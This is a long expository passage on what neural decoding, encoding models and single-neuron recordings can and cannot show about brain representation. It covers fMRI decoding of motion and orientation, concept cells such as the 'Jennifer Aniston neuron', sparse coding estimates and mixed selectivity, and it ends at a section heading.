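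Much of the dispute concerns functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into blocks called voxels, typically a little over 2 millimetres on each side. The decoder gets one number per voxel, averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

In 2001, Haxby and colleagues used this approach to study a part of the temporal lobe where other researchers had found a patch specialised for faces. They left the patch out of the analysis and could still tell from the surrounding voxels when people were looking at faces. Under the dictum, this is strong evidence that the surrounding cortex represents faces too.

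Some conclusions from decoding studies don't depend on assuming that a brain area represents whatever can be decoded from it. In 2008, a group led by Mark Williams showed people objects away from the centre of gaze and decoded the objects' shapes from the part of V1 that serves the centre. They concluded that later areas send signals back to V1. This conclusion is about where signals travel, so it can be true whether or not V1 represents shape.

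### The argument for the dictum

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum from four premises:

1. If a decoder can tell two stimuli apart from the activity they evoke, the activity contains information about which one appeared.

2. If the brain uses a pattern of activity as a code for something, there must be some way to decode it.

3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.

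4. A linear decoder works much as a neuron does when it reads the output of other neurons, so whatever a linear decoder can extract is in a format the brain can use.

The premise that codes must be decodable gives the dictum little support, because it implies that represented information can be decoded, and the dictum is the converse. The argument therefore depends mostly on the similarity between linear decoders and neurons. The meaning of "format" helps explain why anyone would rely so heavily on that similarity.

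### The same information in a different format

Later visual areas get all their visual information from the retina, yet nobody thinks that the retina recognises cats. David Cox, a vision scientist, concludes that vision is a problem of format, in which the later stages rearrange the information so that a neuron further on can use it to guide action.

In a toy example, two neighbouring light-sensitive cells have responses r₁ and r₂, each 1 if the cell is lit and 0 if it is dark. An edge falls between them when exactly one is lit. If all four combinations of lit and dark are equally common, the two responses together carry the full 1 bit of information about whether there is an edge.

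A linear decoder cannot detect an edge when an edge means that exactly one of the two cells is lit. Suppose each cell's response r is 1 when it is lit and 0 when it is dark, and the decoder reports an edge whenever w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ is greater than a threshold θ. To be right when only one cell is lit, it needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. To be right when both are dark, it needs θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so it wrongly reports an edge when both cells are lit. No choice of weights and threshold gets more than three of the four cases right.

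If we add a third neuron that fires only when both cells are lit, then r₃ = r₁ × r₂. This neuron adds no information, because r₁ and r₂ already determine r₃. But r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ equals 1 when there is an edge and 0 when there is not, so a linear decoder with access to all three responses can always tell whether there is an edge.

In 2013, Kriegeskorte and Kievit used this difference to define explicit representation. By their definition, a population of neurons *explicitly represents* a property if a linear combination of the neurons' activities is enough to read it out. The group of three meets this definition for edges, but the two light-sensitive cells do not.

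Linear decoding can reveal format only if the decoder succeeds on stimuli it was not trained on. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe a decoder that learns to tell one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. It would work on new responses to those two pictures in almost any visual area, including the retina, because the pictures differ in many ways. Adding more pictures does not help if the researcher trains and tests on the same ones, because a decoder with many weights can fit the peculiarities of a large set.

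Even then, the researcher does not know which features the area uses to separate the animals. The shape of the ears or the eyes alone might be enough. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest making artificial images that contain only some of these features and checking whether a decoder trained on natural photographs still works on them.

### Flexible decoders

A nonlinear decoder could multiply r₁ by r₂ itself and find the edge from the two light-sensitive cells alone. The researcher might then credit the cells with a step that the decoder had performed. With a powerful enough decoder, one could extract almost any visual feature from the retina. Kamitani and Tong warned in 2005 that the results of such methods might reflect the tuning of the algorithm and not that of the brain, and most researchers have since preferred linear decoders. (Researchers who train probes on artificial networks have the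 same worry, and use control tasks to check how much a probe has learned by itself.)

Ritchie and colleagues' central objection is that linear decoders are also too flexible, or "greedy". A neuron can use only the connections it has, whereas a linear decoder receives input from every voxel or neuron in the chosen region, and fitting gives it whatever weights best separate the researcher's categories. It may therefore rely on differences that no neuron uses. So although a linear decoder performs the same kind of arithmetic as a neuron, it may not be a good stand-in for any particular neuron.

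Decoders use any information that helps them, so they can succeed on activity from much of the brain. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* cites a study that decoded reinforcement, the processing of reward and punishment, from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain. Reinforcement may affect activity that widely, but saying that all of those regions have the function of representing it would not help us tell them apart.

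### Motion and orientation in the visual cortex

The strongest evidence against the dictum comes from areas where decades of recording from single neurons have shown what the neurons respond to. In humans, MT belongs to a cluster of motion areas known as V5/MT+. Most MT cells are selective for the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet decoders often do better with V1. Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009), in *The Coding of Color, Motion, and Their Conjunction*, showed volunteers red or green dots that rotated clockwise or counterclockwise. Their decoder identified the direction of rotation with 86% accuracy in V1 but only 65% in V5/MT+. Ranking the areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly suggest that V1 is the motion specialist. Seymour and colleagues did not draw that conclusion, and pointed out that the two areas might differ in their underlying layout.

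*Brain representations of motion and position in the double-drift illusion* summarises later research that suggests what such differences might be. Voxels in V1 and the two areas after it respond more when dots move inward from the edge of the display. The direction of motion therefore changes which part of V1 is most active, and a decoder can use this to identify the direction even if it gets no information from the neurons' preferences for direction. V5/MT+ lacks this bias but has a different one, for motion towards the centre of gaze.

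The layout of V5/MT+ may also make its direction tuning hard to detect with a scanner. *Decoding the direction of imagined visual motion* explains that neighbouring columns of neurons there may prefer opposite directions, so a voxel that covers both would respond about equally to each direction.

However, the inward bias may not account for the 86%, because dots that circle the centre of a round display never move towards or away from its edge. The contrast between V1 and V5/MT+ is well established, but its explanation may differ between displays.

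In *Single-Trial fMRI Decoding of 3D Motion with Stereoscopic and Perspective Cues*, Wen, Thompson and colleagues (2025) could decode whether dots were moving towards or away from the viewer in all four areas they tested, V1 and the motion areas MT, MST and FST. Biases in how V1 and MST respond to different parts of the visual field could explain the result in those two areas. MT and FST were less affected by such biases.

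Decoders identify orientation very well from voxels in V1, which is similarly puzzling. V1 neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns, and in humans the preferred orientation changes over about 2 millimetres. A typical voxel is larger than that, so it should average over columns with different preferences and respond about equally to every orientation.

Ritchie and colleagues list three explanations. Voxels might happen to contain slightly more of one kind of column than another, and the decoder might add up these small imbalances. V1 might have a much coarser bias, such as a preference for lines that point towards the centre of gaze. Or the decoder might rely on the activity where the stripes meet the edge of the window that frames them, since the pattern of this activity changes with the angle of the stripes.

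*Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* supports the second explanation. In a large set of responses to natural scenes, where the stimulus and its frame could not interact in this way, the researchers found a preference throughout V1 for lines pointing to the centre of gaze. They suggest that this preference may be a basic principle of how human V1 is organised. If so, it is unfair to call the bias an artefact, because the decoder would be using a real property of the cortex, though a different one from the fine columns that earlier researchers hoped they were detecting. So even when V1 represents orientation and a decoder recovers it, the representation and the decoder may depend on different aspects of the activity.

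### When the scanner misses what neurons carry

A failure to decode can be just as misleading. Macaque monkeys have several patches of cortex along the temporal lobe whose neurons respond to faces. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System*, compared decoding from fMRI with decoding from single neurons in these patches. With fMRI, they could decode a face's viewpoint, such as whether it was turned to the left, from every patch. They could not decode whose face it was with fMRI, although neurons in the patches towards the front of the brain carried this information very strongly.

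Neurons in the patch known as AL carry information about both viewpoint and identity, but only viewpoint could be detected in the scans. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to clustering. If neurons that prefer the same viewpoint sit close together, some voxels will respond more to one viewpoint than another. Neurons that prefer the same person are more scattered, so their preferences largely cancel out within each voxel.

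Together with the motion results, this shows that the dictum fails even when it is applied only to the areas where decoding works best. Accuracy depends on how neurons are arranged in the cortex as well as on what information they carry, so it can be high in an area that does not represent the feature and at chance in one that does. Recording from single neurons avoids averaging within voxels, but the researcher still chooses the neurons and fits the weights, so the decoder can still use information that the brain does not.

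### Prediction without function

Decoders remain just as useful for prediction. Weiskopf distinguishes two kinds of *reverse inference*, or reasoning from brain activity back to a mental process. In predictive reverse inference, the activity only has to be a reliable sign of the process, as a biomarker is of a disease, while in functional reverse inference, the activity is taken to carry out the process. A decoder that distinguishes pain from warmth might be an excellent indicator of pain even if it relied on activity that plays no part in producing it.

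Weiskopf argues that decoders do not track causes, and that they work just as well when they go against the causal direction by inferring a stimulus from its effects. Engineers who build brain-controlled prosthetic limbs can ignore this because they need the limb to move where the patient intends, and they rarely claim that their decoder resembles anything in the brain. Ritchie and colleagues think that cognitive neuroscientists are usually in no better position than these engineers to draw conclusions about representation from decoding alone.

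Kriegeskorte and Kievit's definition of explicit representation is useful for describing the format of information. It distinguishes the retina from an area where responses to cats and dogs form distinct groups. But it covers only what a later neuron could read, and "represents" ordinarily also means that something uses the information. With fMRI, the definition supports even weaker conclusions, because no neuron takes voxels as its input.

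### Links to behaviour

Comparing decoding with people's behaviour can help show which decodable information the brain uses. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, scanned people while they judged the category of shapes. The researchers could decode the category both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), a later area involved in recognising objects. In the LOC, the pattern was stronger when people answered correctly than when they made a mistake, but in the early areas its strength did not depend on whether the answer was correct. Williams and colleagues concluded that behaviour draws on only some of the decodable patterns.

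This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because an area whose information has nothing to do with the answer would be unlikely to pass the test. But it is a correlation, and a lapse of attention could weaken the pattern in the LOC and also cause the mistake by some other route. The result also does not show that the early areas contribute nothing, since they supply much of the LOC's input. It is equally consistent with the early areas having processed the stimulus correctly and the errors having arisen later.

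Wen and colleagues changed what people saw while keeping the motion on each retina nearly the same. In one condition, the only cue to depth was the difference between the two eyes' images. Rotating both images by 90 degrees removed the impression of depth, and people saw two sheets of dots sliding through each other. Decoding from FST became worse, but decoding from MT did not. Decoding from FST, but not MT, was also better in people who were good at judging depth from this cue. Only seven people took part in the rotation experiment, so the difference needs replication. The design is still useful because it could separate a response to motion on the retina from a response to perceived motion.

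Ritchie and colleagues accept that linking decoded information to behaviour helps to show what the brain represents, but deny that it is enough. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, although V1 mainly processes simple features such as orientation. This activity may contribute to early processing that affects later areas, or it may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses but is in a format the brain cannot use.

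They propose that researchers use the geometry of the neural responses to predict behaviour through a psychological model, rather than only checking whether decoding is better on correct trials. In signal detection theory, for instance, a person decides by comparing noisy evidence with a boundary, and decisions are faster when the evidence lies further from it. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues tested this with a decoder that sorted brain responses into categories. People categorised an object faster when the brain response to it lay further from the decoder's boundary.

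That result supports the idea that the decoder's format resembles one the brain uses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas agree that a decoder that predicts people's choices, including their errors and reaction times, can serve as a rough model of how the brain makes those choices. Still, an area that merely received a copy of the relevant signals could have the same geometry and predict the same reaction times. Ritchie and colleagues do not present these studies as sufficient, and only experiments that silence or stimulate the area can remove the remaining doubt.

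### Encoding models and the choice of features

Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend complementing decoders with *encoding models*, which predict the response from a description of the stimulus. For a sensory area, this is the same direction as the brain's processing. An encoding model also has to account for the whole response, whereas a decoder can succeed by finding one useful difference. Researchers can build a theory of what V1 computes into an encoding model and test whether it predicts responses to new images better than a rival model does.

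A successful encoding model does not show that the neurons encode the model's particular features. Suppose a neuron's response is 3f₁ + f₂, where f₁ measures how animal-like an object is and f₂ measures how large it is. Now define g₁ = f₁ + f₂ and g₂ = f₁ − f₂. The same response is then 2g₁ + g₂. Both models make identical predictions for every object, so no amount of data can show which pair the neuron encodes. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the mistake of reading the features off a successful model the *feature fallacy*. Assumptions about which weights are likely reduce the ambiguity but do not remove it.

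Stimulus features can predict responses even when the responses use a different code. One simulation uses the numbers from 0 to 99,999. Each number's five decimal digits stand for stimulus features, and its 17 binary digits stand for the responses of 17 voxels. A linear regression learns from 90% of the numbers to predict the binary digits from the decimal ones. For each of the 10,000 remaining numbers, the analyst ranks the true binary patterns of all 10,000 by their similarity to the predicted pattern. The model scores 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the right number always ranks first.

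Some of this success comes from the leftmost binary digit, which is 1 for numbers from 65,536 upwards. It is therefore always 1 when the first decimal digit is 7, 8 or 9, and always 0 when that digit is 5 or less. The two codes are systematically related because both stand for the same quantity. But no binary digit stands for a decimal digit, so an analyst who concluded from the score that the "voxels" encode decimal digits would be wrong.

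The score of 0.70 is also well below 1, which a model with the right features could reach because the simulation has no noise. With real recordings, researchers can estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best score any model could achieve given how much the responses vary from trial to trial. A model that beats chance but stays far below the ceiling is missing something. Reaching the ceiling would rule out many rival models, but not those that make the same predictions with different features.

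### What the brain itself can decode

Some philosophers doubt that it matters what a neural state represents. Frances Egan argues that a scientist explains a capacity such as face recognition by describing the mathematical function that the neurons compute and what their activity correlates with. She calls the further claim that the neurons represent faces a "gloss" that helps readers see the point. The scientist could have said that the neurons represent two dots above a curved line, since their activity correlates with that pattern too, but chose faces because readers care about faces.

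Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) defends the explanatory role of content using a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao, who recorded from face cells in macaques. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (the positions of landmarks such as the hairline) and 25 for its appearance (such as the texture of the skin). A cell's response depended on a weighted sum of these numbers. Shape had the most weight for cells in the middle patches, and appearance had the most weight for cells in a patch further forward. Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell perform the same operation, so we can tell them apart only by what they respond to in the world, and that we need this difference to explain how the monkey recognises faces.

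Egan could reply that these are already two different functions because of the weights, or that the correlations she allows into the explanation supply the link to shape and appearance. Heemskerk answers the second point by arguing that there are too many correlations, since faces also tend to appear with hands. The system's own capacities narrow them down, because a state can represent only what earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode.

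Heemskerk illustrates how strict this condition is with a hypothetical neuron that fires 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, but connects only to neurons that respond to any rate above 50 as if it were 50. A researcher recording from the neuron with an electrode could tell green from blue perfectly, but the rest of the brain could not, so on this account the neuron does not represent the difference.

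This is a plausible defence of content, but it does not support the dictum, because it makes a state's content depend on what later stages can extract, which a researcher's decoder does not measure. Chang and Tsao used the responses of about 200 cells to reconstruct the faces their monkeys saw, and they proposed that the brain reads the cells in a similarly simple way. Heemskerk acknowledges that this proposal needs further testing.

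## Giving a meaning to a single neuron

A decoder that combines 200 neurons gives each of them a weight, but the weight reveals little about what the neuron means. Researchers who want to label a single neuron, for example as a neuron for Jennifer Aniston, usually work in five steps. They choose a set of stimuli, measure the neuron's response to each, pick out the stimuli that drive it most, test whether it still responds when they show the same thing in a different way, and look for other things that drive it. Each step involves a choice that can produce a wrong label.

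### From a hundred pictures to a name

The best-known labels for single neurons come from the human medial temporal lobe. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with epilepsy. In an initial screening session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each. They chose some of the pictures after interviewing the patient, because neurons in this region respond more often to things that matter to the person.

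The choice of stimuli limits which labels researchers can give a neuron. If a neuron's preferred person is missing from the set, the neuron will look unresponsive. If the set contains only one blonde actress and a neuron responds to her, researchers can't tell whether it responds to her in particular or to blonde women in general.

To measure a neuron's responses, researchers first have to work out which spikes came from it. A wire in the brain picks up spikes from several neurons at once, and software sorts them by small differences in shape. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes a wire that picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. About 1% of them came from a neuron that responded only to the Taj Mahal, and the researchers could see this response only after separating that neuron's spikes from the rest. Researchers can also mistake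 two neurons for one and report a single cell that responds to two things. This is a real risk because neighbouring neurons in this region usually respond to unrelated things. Of the 993 "units" in the 2005 study, 650 were multi-units, whose spikes may have come from more than one neuron.

Researchers also have to decide how strong a response must be to count. A session has about 47 units and 94 pictures, which makes some 4,400 unit-picture pairs, so a lenient threshold would produce many false responses. Quian Quiroga and colleagues required at least two spikes and a response more than five standard deviations above the unit's baseline. By this standard, 132 of the 993 units responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average. However, a strict threshold misses weak responses, which makes neurons look more selective than they are.

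A neuron's strongest responses suggest a label for it, but a single picture fits many labels. A neuron that responds to a photograph of Jennifer Aniston might be responding to her, to long hair or to a smile. The researchers therefore ran a second session within a few hours, with three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had evoked a response. One unit in the hippocampus fired about five spikes to each of the seven pictures of Aniston on her own and was nearly silent for the other 80 pictures. Those included pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt, so even the label "Jennifer Aniston" is not quite accurate.

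To test for invariance, the researchers measured how well the spike count separated pictures of one person from all the others. Their score, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, equals the probability that a random picture of the person evokes more spikes than a random picture of something else. A neuron that responds no differently to the person scores about 0.5, and the Aniston unit scored 1.00. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 scored higher for the pictures of one person or thing than for any of 99 random groups of pictures. This shows that their responses correlate with the person or thing pictured, but it doesn't explain the correlation. Pictures of the same person tend to share visual features even when the clothes, pose and background change, and a neuron could be responding to those features.

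### Names, smells and memories

Written names are a stronger test, because the letters of a name look nothing like a face. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the words "Halle Berry", but not to pictures of someone else as Catwoman. Quian Quiroga and colleagues used names in 18 of their 21 sessions, and only 8 of the 132 responsive units responded both to pictures of a person or thing and to its written name.

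Later experiments added spoken names. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, cites a neuron that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, to her written name and to a computer voice pronouncing it. It also fired, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Neuroscientists use the term *concept cells* for neurons that respond to one person or thing across pictures, writing and sound.

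The responses depend on what the patient recognises as well as on what is on the screen. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) describes an experiment that used blends of two faces, such as Goldberg's and Bob Marley's. A neuron that responded more to Goldberg than to Marley fired strongly to the blend when the patient recognised Goldberg in it, but not when the patient recognised Marley.

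In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024) extended the search to smell. They recorded 2,416 neurons in 17 patients who smelled 15 odours and, in most sessions, also looked at pictures of the matching objects. One neuron in the amygdala responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the word "banana". Another, in the piriform cortex (the main cortical area for smell), responded to the smell, picture and name of liquorice, but also to the smell of anise. Liquorice sweets often contain anise, so the neuron might have been responding to a learned association or to a similar smell.

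A label such as "banana smell" is also ambiguous because it could refer to the chemicals in the air or to the patient's impression of them. Patients picked the right name from four options on 74% of trials, and Kehl and colleagues used the mistakes to separate the two meanings. A decoder using piriform neurons identified the odour that was present more accurately than the odour the patient named, and the reverse was true for hippocampal neurons.

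Concept cells can also fire without a stimulus. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) had 17 patients learn short stories composed from pictures that had made their neurons fire. While a patient was recalling an item, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala that preferred that item fired more than usual, before any picture appeared. Concept cells for items in the story also fired together during deep sleep that night, though not in story order.

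Most of the selective neurons in this study were not concept cells. Of the 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, only 86 also responded to the matching written name. The researchers had set aside 25 neurons that responded to more than one picture, so the one-to-one match between cells and items partly follows from the definition.

Many of the other responses could have a visual explanation. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, based on 3,173 neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus, proposes that a neuron responds to whatever falls within one region of a space of high-level visual features. If so, a neuron might respond to two people because they look alike.

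Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject a similar account of responses to faces. They object that the study behind it showed each picture only once, set the threshold for a response at just two standard deviations above baseline, and recorded neurons that took about 438 milliseconds to respond, much longer than visual perception takes. The first two objections are strong, but the delay is less decisive, because a late response can still depend on features that earlier areas extracted. Responses to names are much harder to explain by visual features. Only a minority of neurons respond to names, so the two accounts may be right about different neurons.

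### What else drives the neuron

Searching for other stimuli that activate a neuron often changes its label, but experimenters have little time to do this. The neuron that responded to Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. Kubska and Kamiński conclude that the neuron was probably responding to the concept of the series. Arruda and Quian Quiroga disagree because it did not respond to other members of the cast. They suggest that it reflected a personal association between the two actresses. The neuron's responses to the seven original pictures of Aniston fit either explanation as well as they fit the label "Jennifer Aniston".

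Researchers have found many such pairs. One neuron responded to Luke Skywalker and Yoda, and another to the Eiffel Tower and the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A third responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. Sometimes only the patient can explain the result. One unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Bahá'í temple in India in a patient who thought both buildings were the Opera House.

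A label can also go out of date. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment in which Ison and colleagues found neurons that responded to one picture but not another. The researchers then showed the patients composites of the two, such as a familiar person in front of a landmark. After several viewings, the neurons began to respond to the second item as well.

In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many things a typical neuron in this region responds to. Let *a* be the fraction of all the things a person knows that drive the neuron. If the neuron responds to k out of n randomly chosen stimuli, and every value of *a* was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

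P(a | k) ∝ aᵏ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The mean of this distribution is (k + 1) / (n + 2). If a grandmother cell's one preferred thing is among 100 pictures, the estimate is 2/102, or about 2%. A hundred pictures are therefore far too few to show that a neuron responds to only one thing.

Waydo and colleagues got a better estimate, 0.54%, by combining 1,425 units from 34 sessions and accounting for the many that did not respond. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 different things, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. With about a billion neurons in the region, some 5 million would respond to any one thing.

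Such neurons would often look like grandmother cells. If a neuron responds to 0.54% of things and we test 100 at random, it responds to none of them 58% of the time, to exactly one 32% of the time, and to two or more 10% of the time. About three quarters of the neurons that respond to anything would seem to respond to only one thing. Yet if the patient knew 20,000 things, each neuron would respond to about a hundred of them.

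The estimate depends on several assumptions. Lowering the threshold for a response from five standard deviations to three raises the estimate to 1.2%. The model also assumes that every neuron is equally selective. It predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the sessions had about 8 on average. Those 8 responded to nearly as many pictures as the model predicts for all 16. Waydo and colleagues consider the fit good, given how much the sessions differed, but the gap suggests that some neurons respond to many more things than others.

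They regard their figures as upper bounds, because the patients knew the pictures unusually well and electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. They also mention that the neurons might respond to how familiar or recent something is, in which case a neuron might respond to only a few of the several hundred things the patient is currently keeping track of.

### What one firing indicates

Even a low rate of responses to other things matters if the neuron's preferred thing is itself rare. Suppose a neuron fires to 95% of images of a person, X, and to 1% of all other images, and that one image in a thousand shows X. Out of 100,000 images, 100 show X, and the neuron fires to 95 of them. It also fires to 999 of the 99,900 others. By Bayes' rule,

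P(X | fires) = 0.95 × 0.001 / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

When the neuron fires, the image shows X only about 9% of the time.

The same neuron would look much better in the laboratory. If 7 of the 87 pictures show X, as in the Aniston session, then about 89% of the times the neuron fires, the picture shows X. The ROC score would not reveal the problem, because it does not depend on how common X is and would be 0.97 in both cases.

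A neuron that stays silent for 80 other pictures could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%. With that rate, it would stay silent for 80 random pictures about 45% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a researcher would need to show about 3,000 random pictures without a single response, which would take 15 hours at a hundred pictures per half-hour session.

Combining neurons helps here, as it did with the five-neuron majority vote. If two neurons with the rates above are independent in the same sense and both fire, the image shows X about 90% of the time.

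### Describing monkey neurons in words

Researchers can get around the shortage of recording time by testing a model of the neuron. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used *digital twins*, artificial networks trained to predict a recorded neuron's response to any image. The twins modeled 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, a later visual area, all from macaque monkeys.

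For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and kept the 15 with the strongest predicted responses. For neurons with enough baseline activity to show suppression, they also kept the 15 with the weakest. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for each photograph and then condensed the captions into a short hypothesis about what drives or suppresses the neuron. For one V4 neuron, the hypothesis was a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.

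The researchers then tested the hypotheses on new images. An image generator made pictures from each description, and a search over rotations, sizes and positions found the version with the most extreme predicted response. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best picture produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of natural photographs did. Random photographs put through the same search reached this level for only 8.8% of neurons. The results for V1 were almost identical.

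Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested but only 56.6% of those in V1. The V1 descriptions were mostly about the angle, fineness and contrast of edges, which matches what decades of recordings had found. The method therefore gave sensible answers where the answers were already known.

The twins predicted all the responses in these tests, and nobody showed the new images to a monkey. The researchers also kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, which excluded almost half of the recorded V4 neurons. The excluded neurons may be harder to describe. Lad and colleagues add that the twins, the language model and the image generator had all learned from similar kinds of photographs, so their agreement may not extend to other kinds of image.

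The test is also one-sided, because a description passes if the best of its pictures drives the neuron. "Resembles an eye" could pass even if many eyes left the neuron silent, or if many other shapes drove it equally well. Researchers who use language models to describe units in artificial networks face the same problem.

### What drives a unit and what it contributes

Even a complete description of what drives a neuron would not establish what the neuron does for the rest of the system. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) demonstrated this in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, using an artificial network whose task they had chosen. They trained it to take images of smoothly curved, shaded surfaces and output how strongly, and in which direction, each surface curved. The network had a layer of hidden units between its input and output.

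After training, they mapped the pattern of light that drove each hidden unit, much as a physiologist would map a neuron. Many units looked like detectors of bars or edges, similar to the V1 neurons that Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. The network was measuring curvature, but a physiologist who recorded from these units without knowing the task would probably have concluded that it was finding the outlines of objects.

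A unit used to work out which way a cylinder is lying could easily be mistaken for a bar detector. Light falling on a cylinder can leave a bright stripe along its length with darker bands on either side, so a unit that responds to a bright bar at a particular angle helps to show which way the cylinder is lying. The same unit will also respond strongly to a painted bar, even if the network never has to find one.

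Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a unit's function depends on both its *receptive field*, the pattern of input that drives it, and its *projective field*, its effects on the units that receive its output. Two units with the same receptive field can have different projective fields and so contribute to different results. In an artificial network, a researcher can read a unit's direct effects from its outgoing weights. This is much harder in a brain, because a cortical neuron typically connects to thousands of others. V1 neurons may have little to do with shading, but we can't tell from their tuning to bars, which would be useful both for finding edges and for measuring curvature.

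### One concept per cell or a sparse population

The difference between what drives a neuron and what it contributes is also central to the dispute over whether concept cells are grandmother cells. In 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended a *localist* theory, in which each neuron codes for one familiar thing and does not directly contribute to representing anything else. If he is right, a researcher can interpret a single neuron's output without looking at other neurons.

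Roy agrees and argues that such neurons are efficient, because the rest of the brain does not have to interpret a pattern spread over thousands of cells. He also includes neurons that respond to a whole category, such as animals or houses, because he considers categories to be concepts too. This makes the theory easier to confirm but harder to test. *A theory of the brain*, an earlier statement of Roy's view, mentions a neuron that responded to a spider and a snake but not to other animals. With a loose enough definition of a category, one could call this a neuron for frightening animals, and find a similar label for almost any pair of stimuli.

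Roy also cites an estimate that 40% of neurons in the medial temporal lobe are tuned in this explicit way. That is close to the share of *responsive* units that passed the invariance test in 2005 (51 of 132), but those 51 were only 5% of the 993 units recorded.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues interpret concept cells as part of a *sparse* population code, in which each concept activates a small fraction of the neurons and each neuron responds to several concepts. They point out that some of their units responded to more than one person, and that they could test only a tiny fraction of the possible stimuli. They also argue that if each neuron responded to only one thing, they would have been very lucky to find that thing within half an hour.

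If each neuron responded to only one of 10,000 equally likely things, researchers who recorded from 42 units and showed 88 pictures in each session would find about one responsive unit every three sessions. Waydo and colleagues report an average of about eight per session. There is evidence that the brain devotes more neurons to familiar things, and a localist could use this to explain the difference. But almost a fifth of all the neurons would then have to respond to the things in those 88 pictures, which seems too many.

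Localists can also reply, more convincingly, that the Aniston neuron might fire to Kudrow only because seeing Kudrow reminds the patient of Aniston. By Bowers's definition, it would still be a neuron for Aniston, because it would contribute nothing to recognising Kudrow.

The timing of responses is some evidence against this. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that when neurons learned to respond to a second item, the new response was roughly as fast as the original one in about half the cases. If the second item worked only by bringing the first to mind, we would expect a delay. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother-cell idea, objects more generally that Bowers's case relies too much on showing that such cells are possible.

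The sparse account fits the recordings better, but the recordings do not show what a neuron contributes when it fires to its second item. A direct test would be to silence the neurons that respond to both actresses and see whether the patient can still recognise Kudrow. Silencing only one neuron would probably make no difference if millions respond to each actress.

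## Mixed selectivity: neurons that respond to combinations of variables

The neuron that fired to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow responded to two values of one variable, the person in the picture. In brain areas involved in planning and decisions, a neuron's firing often depends on several variables, such as what the animal sees, what it remembers and what it is about to do. Neuroscientists call this *mixed selectivity*. They usually can't name such a neuron after any one variable, but it may help a decoder more than a neuron they can name that way.

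### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed neurons

Suppose a monkey sees squares and triangles, each in red or blue. Let a be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let b be 1 for a square and 0 for a triangle. A neuron's average responses to the four stimuli then fit the equation

r = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b + β₃ab

A neuron has *pure selectivity* if only one variable affects it, so that β₃ is zero and so is either β₁ or β₂. It has *linear mixed selectivity* if both variables affect it and their effects simply add, so that only β₃ is zero. If β₃ is not zero, the effect of colour depends on the shape, and the neuron has *nonlinear mixed selectivity*. Here are the average spike counts of three imaginary neurons:

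| Selectivity | Blue triangle | Red triangle | Blue square | Red square | β₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (colour) | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 9 | 8 | 20 | 8 |

The last column is the *interaction*, which is the effect of red among squares minus the effect of red among triangles. For the third neuron, it is (20 − 8) − (9 − 5) = 8.

Some researchers use these terms differently. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, count neurons with additive effects as pure. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* uses "mixed" only for nonlinear neurons and reports that linear mixing has been observed only marginally in recordings.

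### Testing for an interaction

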